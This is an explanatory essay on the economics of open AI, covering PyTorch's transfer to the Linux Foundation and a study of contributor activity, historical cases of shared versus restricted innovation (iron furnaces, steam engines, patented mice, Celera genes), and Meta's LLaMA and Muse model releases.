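Suppose a chip maker could spend 10 million dollars on code that makes PyTorch run well on its chips. The code will be worth 15 million if PyTorch's owner keeps supporting it, and nothing if the owner drops it. No contract can cover every future redesign, and the owner may one day prefer a rival's chip. If $p$ is the chance of losing support, the investment pays only when

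$$15(1-p) > 10,$$

that is, when $p$ is below one third. The owner need not do anything hostile. A 40 percent chance that it might is enough to stop the work.

A company that only uses PyTorch is in a safer position. If it spends the same 10 million on improvements for its own product and the maintainers later take the library in another direction, it can keep its version and still get, say, 12 million of the 15. Its expected gain is $15(1-p) + 12p$, which is above 10 for any $p$.

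If this is right, replacing Meta's sole control with a board should lead chip makers to contribute more. They are complementors (firms whose product becomes more valuable when it works well with someone else's). Users of PyTorch should carry on as before. Meta should contribute less, since it now has less control over the results of its investment. The theory therefore doesn't predict a rise in total effort.

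### How Yue and Nagle tested it

Yue and Nagle followed 4,138 contributors over 42 months, from April 2020 to September 2023. Meta employed 1,402 of them and other companies employed 569. The other 2,167 were at universities or had no known employer. Yue and Nagle recorded whether each person made at least one commit in each month. They worked out employers from email addresses and GitHub profiles, and manually checked everyone with more than 100 commits.

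The date of the change was harder to fix. Linux Foundation staff told them that Meta had agreed to the deal in principle in spring 2022 and had approached some other companies around then. Yue and Nagle therefore treated April to September 2022 as a transition and everything from October as "after". Without its optional control variables, their regression is

$$Y_{it} = \beta_1\,(\text{Treat}_i \times \text{Transition}_t) + \beta_2\,(\text{Treat}_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \gamma_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

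$Y_{it}$ is 1 if person $i$ committed code in month $t$ and 0 otherwise. The term $\gamma_i$ captures how active that person usually is, $\delta_t$ captures anything that made the month busy or quiet for everyone, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. $\text{Treat}_i$ marks the group of interest, such as employees of chip makers. The main coefficient is $\beta_2$, the difference-in-differences estimate for the period after the transfer.

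Everyone who worked on PyTorch went through the same change at the same time, so no comparison group is fully unaffected. Yue and Nagle used three imperfect comparison groups: contributors with no known company affiliation, employees of firms that don't make chips, and outside firms' contributors to TensorFlow, which stayed under Google's control.

### What changed

The chance that a contributor from an outside firm made a commit in a given month rose from 11.2 to 15.0 percent. Yue and Nagle describe this as a rise of about 25 percent, but they divided by the later figure. Relative to the starting level, the rise is 35 percent. Contributors without a known company also became slightly more active. The outside firms' gain was 3.1 percentage points larger than theirs, but this difference has a standard error of about 2 points and is not statistically significant, so chance alone could easily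 have produced it.

The average combines two groups that moved in opposite directions. Among employees of chip makers, the monthly chance of a commit doubled, from 9.9 to 20.2 percent. (The paper's figure of 47 percent again uses the later level.) Among other outside firms, it fell from 12.0 to 10.7 percent, a change too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The statistically solid gap between the two groups is the study's main result. Nvidia contributed less than before, but every other chip maker became more active, most clearly Google, Intel and Apple. Google counts as a chip maker here because nearly all its PyTorch commits were about its TPU chips.

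Meta's contributions rose to an unusual peak during the transition, then fell sharply after the announcement to roughly their average for the two years before the transition. The decline is statistically significant only if the comparison starts later, for example with the last year before the transition. The decline may reflect weaker incentives or ordinary turnover. Many experienced Meta engineers made their last commits just before the announcement, and in *Leaving Meta and PyTorch*, Chintala (2025) recalls returning to the project around 2022 because three senior colleagues had left.

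Total participation hardly changed. Yue and Nagle report a very small net increase in one part of the paper and none in another. This is unsurprising, because Meta contributed far more than the chip makers. The nine most active chip makers made about 7,900 commits between them over the whole period, so a 15 percent fall at Meta would have cancelled a doubling at all nine.

Chip makers do not seem to have been simply filling in for the departing Meta engineers. Yue and Nagle divided the code into 158 areas and compared the six months before the transition with the six months after the announcement. For every 100 commits that Meta cut in an area, chip makers tended to make about 10 fewer and outside firms as a whole about 24 fewer. This suggests that outside firms prefer to build on code that the sponsor is still actively developing.

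### Was it the change of control?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, two months into the "after" period. Demand for AI chips soared, which would have made good PyTorch support more valuable to chip makers whoever ran the project. But between April and September, chip makers' employees had already become 7.6 points more likely to commit, compared with unaffiliated contributors. ChatGPT can't explain that increase, though it may help explain why it lasted.

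Yue and Nagle's other answer is to compare PyTorch with TensorFlow. They reason that if the boom had made chip support more valuable everywhere, chip makers should have done more for TensorFlow as well. Outside firms had been withdrawing from TensorFlow well before 2022, so the two libraries could not be compared directly. Instead, Yue and Nagle took the change among chip makers relative to other firms on PyTorch and subtracted the same relative change on TensorFlow. This "triple difference" assumes only that, without the change in control, the gap between chip makers and other firms would have moved similarly on both libraries. They found no sign that it had diverged before then. The levels below are calculated from their coefficients.

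| Monthly chance of a commit | Before | After | Change in points | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, chip makers | 10.2% | 19.9% | +9.7 | +95% |
| PyTorch, other firms | 12.3% | 10.4% | −1.9 | −15% |
| TensorFlow, chip makers | 17.8% | 14.3% | −3.5 | −20% |
| TensorFlow, other firms | 9.5% | 4.2% | −5.3 | −56% |

The gap moved by 11.6 points in the chip makers' favour on PyTorch and by 1.8 points on TensorFlow. Yue and Nagle's estimate is the difference between the two, 9.8 points, which is statistically significant. They conclude that the shift toward chip makers happened only on PyTorch.

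The contrast is much weaker in percentages. On TensorFlow, chip makers lost a fifth of their activity while other firms lost more than half. Chip makers' activity therefore rose by about 80 percent relative to other firms' on TensorFlow, compared with 130 percent on PyTorch. By this measure, most of the shift toward chip makers also occurred on TensorFlow, although its governance had not changed. Neither scale is obviously the right one, which is a reason to put less weight on the TensorFlow comparison than the paper does.

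The surge of interest in language models would also have raised the value of PyTorch support more than support for the other library, because researchers had largely settled on PyTorch by late 2022. A chip maker could also have moved money from one library to the other. Yue and Nagle think this unlikely because only 29 people contributed to both, and they excluded those people. But a company can shift its budget without reassigning anyone, by hiring for one team and not replacing people who leave the other.

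The Linux Foundation took technical control of only PyTorch's main code repository, one of more than seventy. Google's TPU work went mostly into a separate one. When Yue and Nagle restricted the analysis to the main repository, the estimate fell from 9.8 points to 6.3 and was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the effect on the number of commits was no longer significant. They call these results equivalent to the main ones, which seems to overstate the similarity.

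Chip makers without a seat on the original board increased their work more than those that had one, which also fits the theory poorly. Yue and Nagle reply that joining the board was optional and that every firm benefited when Meta lost the power to act alone. They suggest that Nvidia had little to fear from Meta, since everybody used its chips, and that it had less reason to invest once its own influence was diluted. Both explanations are reasonable, but if both are accepted, few patterns would have counted against the theory.

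It is uncertain how much control Meta gave up. Yue and Nagle suppose that the board might decide whether PyTorch keeps supporting a particular chip, and Linux Foundation staff told them that such questions did come before it. But the charter, at least in its 2026 version, leaves technical matters to the maintainers. Outside firms may have responded to the looser merge rules of 2022 rather than to the transfer. Those rules gave some of their engineers a direct say over code. Meta's control also had not kept every chip maker away. PyTorch offered its first official package for AMD's graphics chips in March 2021, a year and a half before the transfer.

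Chip makers clearly contributed more to PyTorch from 2022 onwards. Relief that Meta no longer had sole control is plausibly part of the reason, but we can't tell how large a part from a single event in such an unusual year. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation and GitHub, although the finding of almost no net gain is unlikely to be what either funder wanted.

Even a firm answer about the effect of giving up control would not show whether AI progress sped up, because commits measure activity. A commit may do anything from correcting a spelling mistake to making a new processor usable. If the extra work let researchers train networks on cheaper chips from AMD, Intel or Google, it may have mattered a great deal, since dependence on Nvidia was one of the drawbacks of having PyTorch as the standard. Yue and Nagle have no data on chip prices, training speed or research results,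 so their study can help show whether others contribute improvements back, but not whether the field moves faster as a result.

### The entrenchment critique

Some critics of "open" AI, including David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker in 2023, have argued that a company can gain power over a technology by giving it away. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) summarises their criticism that large companies promote open source as an alternative to their own concentrated power while using it to set industry standards, profit from users' improvements and shape researchers' tools and habits. The same few companies control the chips, data and computing centres, so a newcomer with free software still depends on them. Osborne also quotes a leaked Google memo from 2023 that advised the company to "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us".

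PyTorch's history supports much of this. Meta's systems took in outside improvements automatically. Three years after the transfer, PyTorch's lead maintainer, Chintala, still worked at Meta. When he left the company in November 2025, he described the job as probably "one of the AI industry's most leveraged seats". PyTorch's list of maintainers, updated in April 2026, still lists him as lead, so the post at least did not depend on working at Meta.

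It is less clear what advantage Meta entrenched. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon have all built AI products on PyTorch without paying Meta, and some of those products compete with Meta's. Nvidia, whose chips PyTorch supported first and best, probably gained more market power than Meta did from PyTorch becoming the standard. Meta's decision to share control of the library is also hard to explain if that control was so valuable. Yue and Nagle call the decision puzzling and speculate that by 2022 companies could see more clearly how they would make money from AI, so keeping every option open was worth less to Meta than attracting other firms' investment. A critic could answer that Meta gave up little control because it kept most of the maintainers.

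Osborne's own research is about why companies make such donations. It covers 43 AI software projects that companies gave to the Linux Foundation, and draws on their technical pitches beforehand, their blog posts afterwards, a questionnaire and interviews. Companies hoped shared governance would help them attract outside contributors, cut development costs and influence industry standards. The finding is more believable because so many commercial motives appear even in the pitches and blog posts, which are written to persuade and would be expected to exaggerate public spirit. Osborne also found that individual developers often championed a donation inside their company, which suggests that some of these decisions began with people well below those who set corporate strategy.

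The critics and the companies largely agree on motives. Chintala's farewell thanks Zuckerberg and Mike Schroepfer, Meta's former technology chief, for believing that open-sourcing is "a sound business strategy". They disagree about the consequences. Defenders of corporate open source can point out that a sponsor needn't be generous for others to benefit, since Meta paid for about seven in ten of PyTorch's commits and its rivals used the results for free. Yue and Nagle warn regulators and open-source advocates who favour shared governance in every case that a sponsor may stop paying if it loses control. Their evidence suggests that outside firms also tend to pull back from the same parts of the code. A foundation doesn't necessarily end corporate dominance either. Osborne cites research finding that about a tenth of the companies in OpenStack, a family of cloud-computing projects, made 80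 percent of the commits.

The critique is mostly about power, and a standard can strengthen its sponsor while saving everyone else time. Entrenchment would slow the field if it kept people from trying better tools. The growth of JAX suggests that PyTorch's entrenchment has not done this, but JAX has Google's money behind it, so its growth is weaker evidence that a rival with less funding could succeed.

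## Earlier tests of openness: furnaces, mice and genes

Nobody can compare PyTorch with an otherwise identical closed version, but other fields allow closer comparisons. In nineteenth-century Britain, rival firms shared their designs in some districts and periods and guarded them in others. Around 2000, biologists could use some laboratory mice and genes freely, while companies controlled access to others. Economists have compared how much research followed from the freely available ones and the controlled ones.

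### Rivals who shared their designs

In 1983 the economic historian Robert Allen coined the term collective invention for competing firms freely sharing the design and performance of their equipment. His example was the iron industry of Cleveland, in north-east England, from 1850 to 1875. Firms there spent little on research, but when one built a new blast furnace, its competitors learned its design and fuel consumption, and the next firm to build could make its furnace a little taller or blow in hotter air. Over the period, firms saved fuel by raising the usual furnace height from about 50 feet to 80 or more and the air temperature from about 600 to 1,400 degrees Fahrenheit.

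Sharing cost these firms little, because they were going to build the furnaces anyway. Each firm paid only for its own furnaces but learned from all those in the district. Secrets were also hard to keep when the same consulting engineers worked for several firms. Many firms also owned local ore, which became more valuable as everyone's furnaces improved.

Nuvolari's *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001) describes a similar arrangement among Cornwall's steam engineers. The county's copper and tin mines needed constant pumping, and their coal came by sea from Wales, so mine owners cared a great deal about fuel consumption. Engineers rated an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. In 1772 John Smeaton built an engine of the old Newcomen type with a duty of about 9.5 million. James Watt's design, patented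 in 1769, eventually reached 26 million.

Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged mines a third of the money the mines saved on coal. A mine that would have spent £1,000 a year on coal with Smeaton's engine would spend about £365 with Watt's. Of the £635 saved, it would pay the partners £212 and keep the other £423. Mine owners welcomed these terms at first but came to resent them, partly because the partners refused to license the invention to local engineers who wanted to improve it. The best-known engineer they obstructed was Jonathan Hornblower, who had developed an engine that used the steam twice.

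The patent expired in 1800. In 1811 Joel Lean began to publish regular comparisons of engines working in Cornwall, known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*. P2P Foundation's *Collective Invention of Steam Engines*, a wiki article based on Nuvolari's work, says that few of the engineers took out patents. Mines hired engineers job by job, so publishing a high figure in the *Reporter* was good advertising. Investors also had reason to favor publication, because they often held shares in several mines and gained when any of them saved coal. By 1845 Cornish engines were more than three times as efficient as Boulton and Watt's had been in 1800, according to P2P Foundation's *Open Innovation in the 18th Century Cornish Tin Mines*.

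This looks like a lasting change in the rate of progress, which is the strongest claim made for openness. However, the best duty had also risen by a factor of about 2.75 in the less than thirty years between Smeaton's engine and Watt's mature design, and Watt made that advance under a patent. Cornish engineers also began using high-pressure steam at about the time the *Reporter* appeared, and this would have saved coal even if they had shared less information. No comparable region adopted high-pressure steam without such a publication, so it is hard to separate the two effects.

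### Genetically engineered mice

The mice come closer to an experiment. By the late 1980s biologists had three new ways to alter a mouse's genes. The knock-out method deletes a gene, the Onco method inserts one that makes the mouse prone to cancer, and Cre-lox switches a gene off in a chosen tissue. All three were patented. The University of Utah never enforced its knock-out patent, and the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse supplier, sold knock-out mice at roughly cost. DuPont, the chemical company, controlled the patents on the other two and enforced them.

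Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008) describe DuPont's terms in the first draft of *Of Mice and Academics*. Scientists had to report their progress to the company every year and accept limits on sharing mice with colleagues. DuPont also claimed "reach-through" rights, a share of the revenue from any product the research led to. A laboratory could breed its own mouse instead, but that took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patent. After years of complaints, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached agreements with DuPont over Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and Onco mice in July 1999. Academic researchers could then get either kind under a simple free licence, without reach-through rights.

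Biologists announce a new mouse in a paper, and later users of the mouse normally cite that paper. In the fuller draft of the following year, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) therefore counted citations to 2,171 such papers, published between 1987 and 1998. The papers had received 432,083 citations by 2006. The agreements affected 130 of the mice (28 Cre-lox and 102 Onco), and the other 2,041, nearly all knock-outs, were the comparison group.

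The method is difference-in-differences in percentage form. In simplified notation, the expected number of citations to paper $j$ in year $t$ is

$$E[C_{jt}] = \exp(\gamma_j + \beta_t + \delta_{a} + \psi_0\,\text{Window}_{jt} + \psi_1\,\text{Post}_{jt}).$$

$\gamma_j$ allows for some papers being more popular than others, $\beta_t$ for the general growth of the field, and $\delta_a$ for the rise and fall of citations as a paper ages. $\text{Window}_{jt}$ marks the year of the agreement and the year after, when most new work was still unpublished, and $\text{Post}_{jt}$ marks the years after that. The estimate of $\psi_1$ is 0.264, and $e^{0.264} \approx 1.30$, so the agreements raised annual citations by about 30 percent. The increase was 22 percent in the first three years after the window and 43 percent later.

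Much of the new work came from people who had not used the mouse before, and it often went in new directions.

| Feature of the citing papers | New to that mouse | Seen before with that mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13% (not significant) |
| Institution | +27% | +13% |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |
| Subject keywords | +26% | slight fall (not significant) |

The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains why the newcomers matter. A laboratory that already has a mouse tends to keep using it for the same line of work. Costly access discourages speculative projects most, because a laboratory with an odd idea that will probably fail won't pay a large fee or sign away future revenue to try it.

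The effects also differed between the two kinds of mice. The Jackson Laboratory had been supplying Onco mice since the early 1990s in defiance of DuPont, so the 1999 agreement mainly removed the legal risk of using them. Citations in applied journals, where that risk was greatest, rose by 57 percent, while those in basic-research journals didn't change significantly. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and their citations in basic journals more than doubled while those in applied journals stayed flat. The exact size of that increase is unreliable because there were only 28 Cre-lox mice, but the pattern is consistent with the different barriers researchers had faced.

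In *Économie de la science*, lecture slides that cover the study, Aghion (2016) reports a version of the analysis that allows for both a one-time gain and a faster growth rate. Relative to the comparison group, citations to the affected mice jumped by about 15 percent and then grew about 5 percent a year faster than before. The two groups' trends had not differed before the agreements. The effect on the use of these mice was evidently still growing several years later.

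Biology as a whole may have gained much less research than the 30 percent increase for these mice suggests, because some scientists may simply have switched from knock-outs. Switching would be hard to detect because the knock-outs, which serve as the comparison group, drew so many more citations. Judging by the average citation rates in the 2009 draft, the affected mice drew roughly 1,700 citations a year in total and the knock-outs about 40,000. Even if every extra citation had been diverted from the knock-outs, they would have lost only about 1 percent. The rise in new keywords is some evidence against pure switching, since it suggests that scientists were using these mice to study new questions.

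Cheaper access could also have discouraged scientists from making new mice by reducing the reward they could expect. In the published version of the paper, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) found no decline in new mice. But most of these scientists were academics, who work for publications and reputation as well as money. Counting mice also can't show how willing DuPont was to pay for the next technique.

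### Genes that Celera sequenced first

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories posted each gene online within a day of sequencing it. Celera, a company founded in 1998, set out to sequence the genome faster and sell access to the data. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Some genes were then available only from Celera for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them again.

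Academics could use Celera's data in non-commercial research free of charge, but they could not pass it on. Universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory for fuller access, and drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on one of the genes had to negotiate a licence.

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) tracked 27,882 genes, including 1,682 that Celera had held. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers about each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Companies and medical centres were using 3.0 percent of the Celera genes in diagnostic tests, compared with 5.4 percent of the others.

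Part of this gap arose from differences between the genes rather than from Celera's terms. The public project had deliberately started with genes of known medical importance, such as the one for Huntington's disease, which left Celera with less interesting ones. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap shrank to between 20 and 30 percent.

She also compared Celera's genes with each other. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict its release date. Publications on each group increased in the year it was released, and the two groups soon attracted similar numbers of papers per year. But scientists had linked fewer of the late-released genes to a trait or disease, and the gap remained at the end of the decade. The difference is statistically significant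 only in some years. Williams could not reject the simplest explanation, that a year of restriction led to the loss of a year of research, which scientists never made up. The loss would then be a one-time effect.

Celera may still have helped genetics overall. After the company announced its plan, the public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers thought competition was the reason. If they were right, all the genes became available up to two years sooner. By comparison, losing 25 percent of the research on 6 percent of the genes would reduce the total by about 1.5 percent, even if Celera's genes would otherwise have drawn average interest. Williams does not try to determine whether the benefit outweighed the loss. She suggests that a lump-sum payment to Celera for releasing its data might have been better than the restrictions, because it would have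 rewarded the company without impeding research.

### Where openness made little difference

Williams later studied actual gene patents with Bhaven Sampat and got a very different answer. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), they found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on follow-on research. They matched the gene sequences claimed in US patent applications to later research and product development. Patented genes looked more valuable than unpatented ones even before anyone had patented them, so simply comparing the two groups would have been misleading. Sampat and Williams used two other methods, and both gave the same result. One compared genes in successful and unsuccessful applications. The other used the fact that some patent examiners are much more lenient than others, which makes approval partly a matter of luck.

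The evidence on patents in other fields is mixed. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2014) studied patents whose owners defended them before the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. The court assigns judges at random, so a patent's survival depends partly on which judges hear the case. When the court struck down a patent, later patents cited it 50 percent more often, on average. The increase occurred in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. It also came entirely from cases where a large firm lost its patent and small firms then built on the invention.

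The evidence on free access to scientific papers is weaker still, though one of the studies is a randomised trial. Philip Davis and colleagues, in *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations* (2008), randomly chose 247 of 1,619 articles in physiology journals and made them free to read. Readers downloaded the full text of the free articles 89 percent more often. About a year after publication, however, 59 percent of the free articles had been cited, compared with 63 percent of the rest. Mark McCabe and Christopher Snyder, in *Identifying the Effect of Open Access on Citations* (2014), found that citations rose by 8 percent on average when a science journal became free. Top journals got most of the benefit and the lowest-ranked ones lost citations, perhaps because free articles compete for the same readers.

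Kevin Bryan and Yasin Ozcan looked at inventors as well as academics in *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention* (2021). In 2008 the NIH began requiring free online copies of the research it funded. Patents then cited that research 12 to 27 percent more often, while citations by academics did not change.

### Why the effects differ so much

Most of these results make sense if openness helps only people who could not already get what they needed. University scientists usually have library subscriptions or can ask an author for a copy, so a free article saves them a little trouble. Inventors at small companies often have neither, which would explain why the NIH rule's effect showed up in patents and not in academic papers. Patented gene sequences are also public, and scientists can usually study them without the owner knowing or objecting. DuPont's customers, by contrast, needed a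 live animal that took 18 months to replace, and Celera's needed data that nobody else had.

Commercial users also need a licence, which exposes them to the same hold-up problem that Yue and Nagle described for chip makers. In principle, an owner and a follow-on inventor should reach a deal whenever there is money to be made, provided they negotiate before development. Suppose a diagnostic test costs 6 million dollars to develop and will earn 10 million. If the two sides negotiate beforehand, they can share the 4 million profit. If they negotiate afterwards and split the 10 million in revenue evenly, the developer loses 1 million. Williams cites a study of licences in chemicals and pharmaceuticals in which only 23 percent were agreed beforehand, and Celera's also seem usually to have come late. This kind of failure is more likely when many small firms face one large owner, which fits Galasso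 and Schankerman's result.

None of this fully explains the differences between industries. Drug companies care about patents more than almost anyone, yet Galasso and Schankerman found no effect in the drug industry. Perhaps drug firms are practised at licensing, or a single patent covers a drug more clearly than it covers an electronic device, which may depend on hundreds of patents.

### How an AI release compares

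A large language model resembles a Cre-lox mouse in the ways that mattered most: it is a general-purpose research tool, it is expensive to build from scratch, and its developer can exclude other researchers by keeping the weights private, since they need the weights to fine-tune the model or examine its internals. If the mice are a guide, releasing weights should have its largest effect on newcomers and unusual projects, and a simple count of papers would show only part of that effect.

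But someone without the weights can still pay to use a closed model, at a published price and without negotiating. That is enough for many purposes, and in those cases an open release may matter no more than a free article matters to a professor with a good library. Researchers can also choose among several open models, whereas Celera's genes had no substitutes, so one more release may add much less than the first did.

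Custom licences, unlike permissive ones, can recreate the hold-up problem even when the weights are free to download. Under Muse Spark Open's licence, for example, a company that succeeds in selling access to the model has to negotiate with Meta after it has already paid for development.

Cleveland's iron makers and Cornwall's engineers told their rivals how they had built each furnace or engine and how it performed, and the rivals reported back. Most AI releases don't involve this kind of exchange. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets a working model but usually no record of the designs that failed, and doesn't have to report anything in return. Fully open projects such as Olmo are closer to what the Cornish engineers did.

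The benefits of releasing a language model openly may also fade sooner. Scientists were still finding new uses for the mice six years after the agreements, and a gene sequence doesn't go out of date. Better language models often replace older ones within months, so a release has much less time to attract follow-on work. Techniques that people develop on an old model can outlast it, but only if they publish them.

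## Meta releases LLaMA and Llama 2, 2023

Meta's LLaMA models were the first large test of whether releasing weights would do for language models what PyTorch had done for deep learning. On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the first LLaMA only to researchers in universities, companies, governments and civil organisations, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. In early March, someone posted the weights online, where anyone could download them. In July, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that let most companies build products on it.

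The leak gave outsiders a working copy of LLaMA but no right to sell anything they made with it. Biologists were in a similar position with DuPont's Onco mice, and legal permission to use the mice mainly increased applied research. By analogy, the leak should have helped hobbyists and academics most, and Llama 2's licence should have mattered more to companies.

### From open to closed and partly back

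Meta kept releasing weights for the next two years. Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025, and Meta later admitted that some of the published test scores came from specially tuned versions it never released (Kahn, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, 2026). Meta reorganised its AI research, and its next major model was closed.

| Date | Model | What outsiders could get |
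|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Weights, for approved researchers only |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Weights, with commercial use allowed |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Weights, under a custom licence |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Use through Meta's apps; programming access for selected partners |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Weights, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Weights, under a custom licence |

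Kahn points out that Muse Spark was at first even more restricted than its closed rivals, which any programmer could pay to use. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that nine months of work on model design, optimisation and training data let it match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Knowing how would have helped other developers a great deal, but Meta published neither its methods nor the model's weights.

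Meta's return to open weights began with Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics chip (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). The much larger Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had launched in August. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) explains that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing the weights, because a downloaded model runs without the safeguards on Meta's own service.

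Between April and August 2026, people who wanted open weights had plenty of other choices. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, a Substack column from mid-2026, counts five other major laboratories with competitive open models and describes little disruption when Meta left. This is one sign that a single release from Meta added less in 2026 than LLaMA had in 2023, when outsiders had few good alternatives.

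### Why improved weights do not flow back like code

A PyTorch maintainer can read a few changed lines of code, test them and merge them, usually even if another engineer has meanwhile improved a different part of the library. Fine-tuning alters numbers throughout a network, and a maintainer can't tell by reading them whether the change is good. Two good sets of changes may also fail when combined. For example, say a model multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second, and the right answer is four times the input. One developer's training ends with the weights 4 and 1, and another's with 1 and 4, so both copies are correct. If someone averages them, both weights become 2.5, and the combined model multiplies its input by 6.25 instead of 4.

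Developers average fine-tuned copies of real models, and this often works when the copies started from the same weights and have not moved far from them. But developers have to test each combination.

An improvement to one model's weights is also hard to carry over to the next model. Meta trained Llama 2 from scratch, so a weight that someone had adjusted in LLaMA had no particular counterpart in Llama 2. PyTorch's developers, by contrast, kept most of the code, including its fixes, from one version to the next. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, therefore expect outsiders to help a model's owner indirectly. Users find faults, publish training examples and develop better fine-tuning methods, all of which the owner can use in its next model.

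Few outsiders can build that next model themselves, so most must wait for a rich organisation to do it. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, a developer runs thousands of graphics chips, sometimes for months, to produce a base model that can continue any text. This costs tens of millions of dollars for a leading model. Fine-tuning then adapts the base model to a particular purpose, often with only 10,000 to 100,000 examples and at a small fraction of the cost, which many outsiders can afford.

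The contrast with PyTorch is smaller in practice than in principle, because Meta's staff made about 70% of PyTorch's commits. Still, a company like Quansight could make thousands of changes to PyTorch with 22 people, while a group that size would have needed an enormous budget for chips to pre-train Llama 3.

### What outsiders gave back

By late 2023 Meta had counted more than 30 million downloads of LLaMA-based models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* describes a later Linux Foundation survey, commissioned by Meta, in which 89 percent of organisations that used AI used open-source AI in some form. Two thirds of those surveyed believed it was cheaper to deploy than closed models. These figures measure adoption and expected savings, and the better evidence that users made improvements comes from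 particular tools and methods.

About a week after the leak, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It relied on quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits and which Zuckerberg would soon mention to investors. The smallest LLaMA had about 7 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits each, they fill 14 gigabytes of memory, more than many laptops could spare. At 4 bits each, they fill 3.5 gigabytes, but the model loses some accuracy. Researchers had already published ways to quantize language models, so Gerganov's contribution was mainly a practical tool. He very probably would not have written it that month without LLaMA's weights.

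Cheap fine-tuning relied on an older idea too. Researchers at Microsoft had published a method called LoRA in 2021. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

$W$ is one of the model's tables of weights. If it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. $B$ might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4 percent as many, and only these change during training. According to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, methods like this let a developer adapt a general model to a specialised task in hours on one high-end graphics chip.

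In March 2023 a group at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions for less than 600 dollars and called the result Alpaca. Later developers went further in narrow fields. Habibi mentions WizardCoder and MathCoder, two models built on the LLaMA family that came close to or slightly passed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on one test of programming and one of school mathematics. Llama 2 was far behind on both. The developers of the two models reported these results themselves, and GPT-4 was much better at most other things, but the models were real improvements that Meta had not made.

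Closed models also contributed, however. The Stanford group trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated with one of OpenAI's models. The open base model made it cheap to copy a skill that OpenAI's model already had. Such copying helps open models catch up and gives many more people the use of the skill, but it does not make the most advanced models more capable.

The third example is vLLM, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in June 2023. It is a serving tool, software that runs a model for many users at once. While a model generates a reply, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) so far. Earlier tools commonly reserved enough memory for the longest possible reply. If a chip has room for 40,000 tokens and a reply may reach 2,000, a tool that reserves the maximum can handle 20 conversations at once. If the average conversation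 uses 500 tokens, three quarters of that memory is idle. vLLM allocates memory in small blocks as each reply grows, so the same chip could handle nearly 80 conversations.

The Berkeley group tested vLLM on LLaMA and on OPT, an older model family that Meta had also released, so it might well have built the tool without LLaMA. But it could hardly have built it without any open weights, because users of a closed model cannot change how the developer's servers manage memory.

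Meta now lists both tools, llama.cpp and vLLM, among the programs that run Muse Spark Open, and it advertises that the model fits on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The model's 816 billion weights would take up about 1,630 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so it fits only at lower precision. vLLM has also become a project of the PyTorch Foundation, where companies can contribute to it as they do to PyTorch.

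The clearest returns from LLaMA were code and methods, which people can merge and reuse, as the PyTorch precedent suggests. They also work with competing models, which makes them true spillovers. Most of them made models cheaper to run or adapt. That can still speed up research, because a group with a fixed budget can try more ideas, but nobody has measured how much of the savings went into new experiments.

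### Did researchers do more after LLaMA?

Habibi, an economist at Bocconi University, asked whether LLaMA had increased research on language models or merely replaced older open models in work that would have happened anyway. He measured research effort by activity on GitHub. He identified about 6,400 language-model researchers from the code published with their papers, excluding anyone who worked at Meta. He compared them with about 4,800 people who had contributed to 20 popular projects not directly related to AI.

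He followed both groups for 21 weeks around the release and counted each person's weekly contributions, which include changes to code, reviews of other people's changes and work on bug reports. He then compared each week with that person's own earlier average:

$$y_{it} = \frac{c_{it} - \bar{c}_{i,\text{pre}}}{\bar{c}_{i,\text{pre}}}.$$

Here $c_{it}$ is the number of contributions person $i$ made in week $t$, and $\bar{c}_{i,\text{pre}}$ is the person's weekly average before the release. A value of 0.5 means 50 percent more activity than before.

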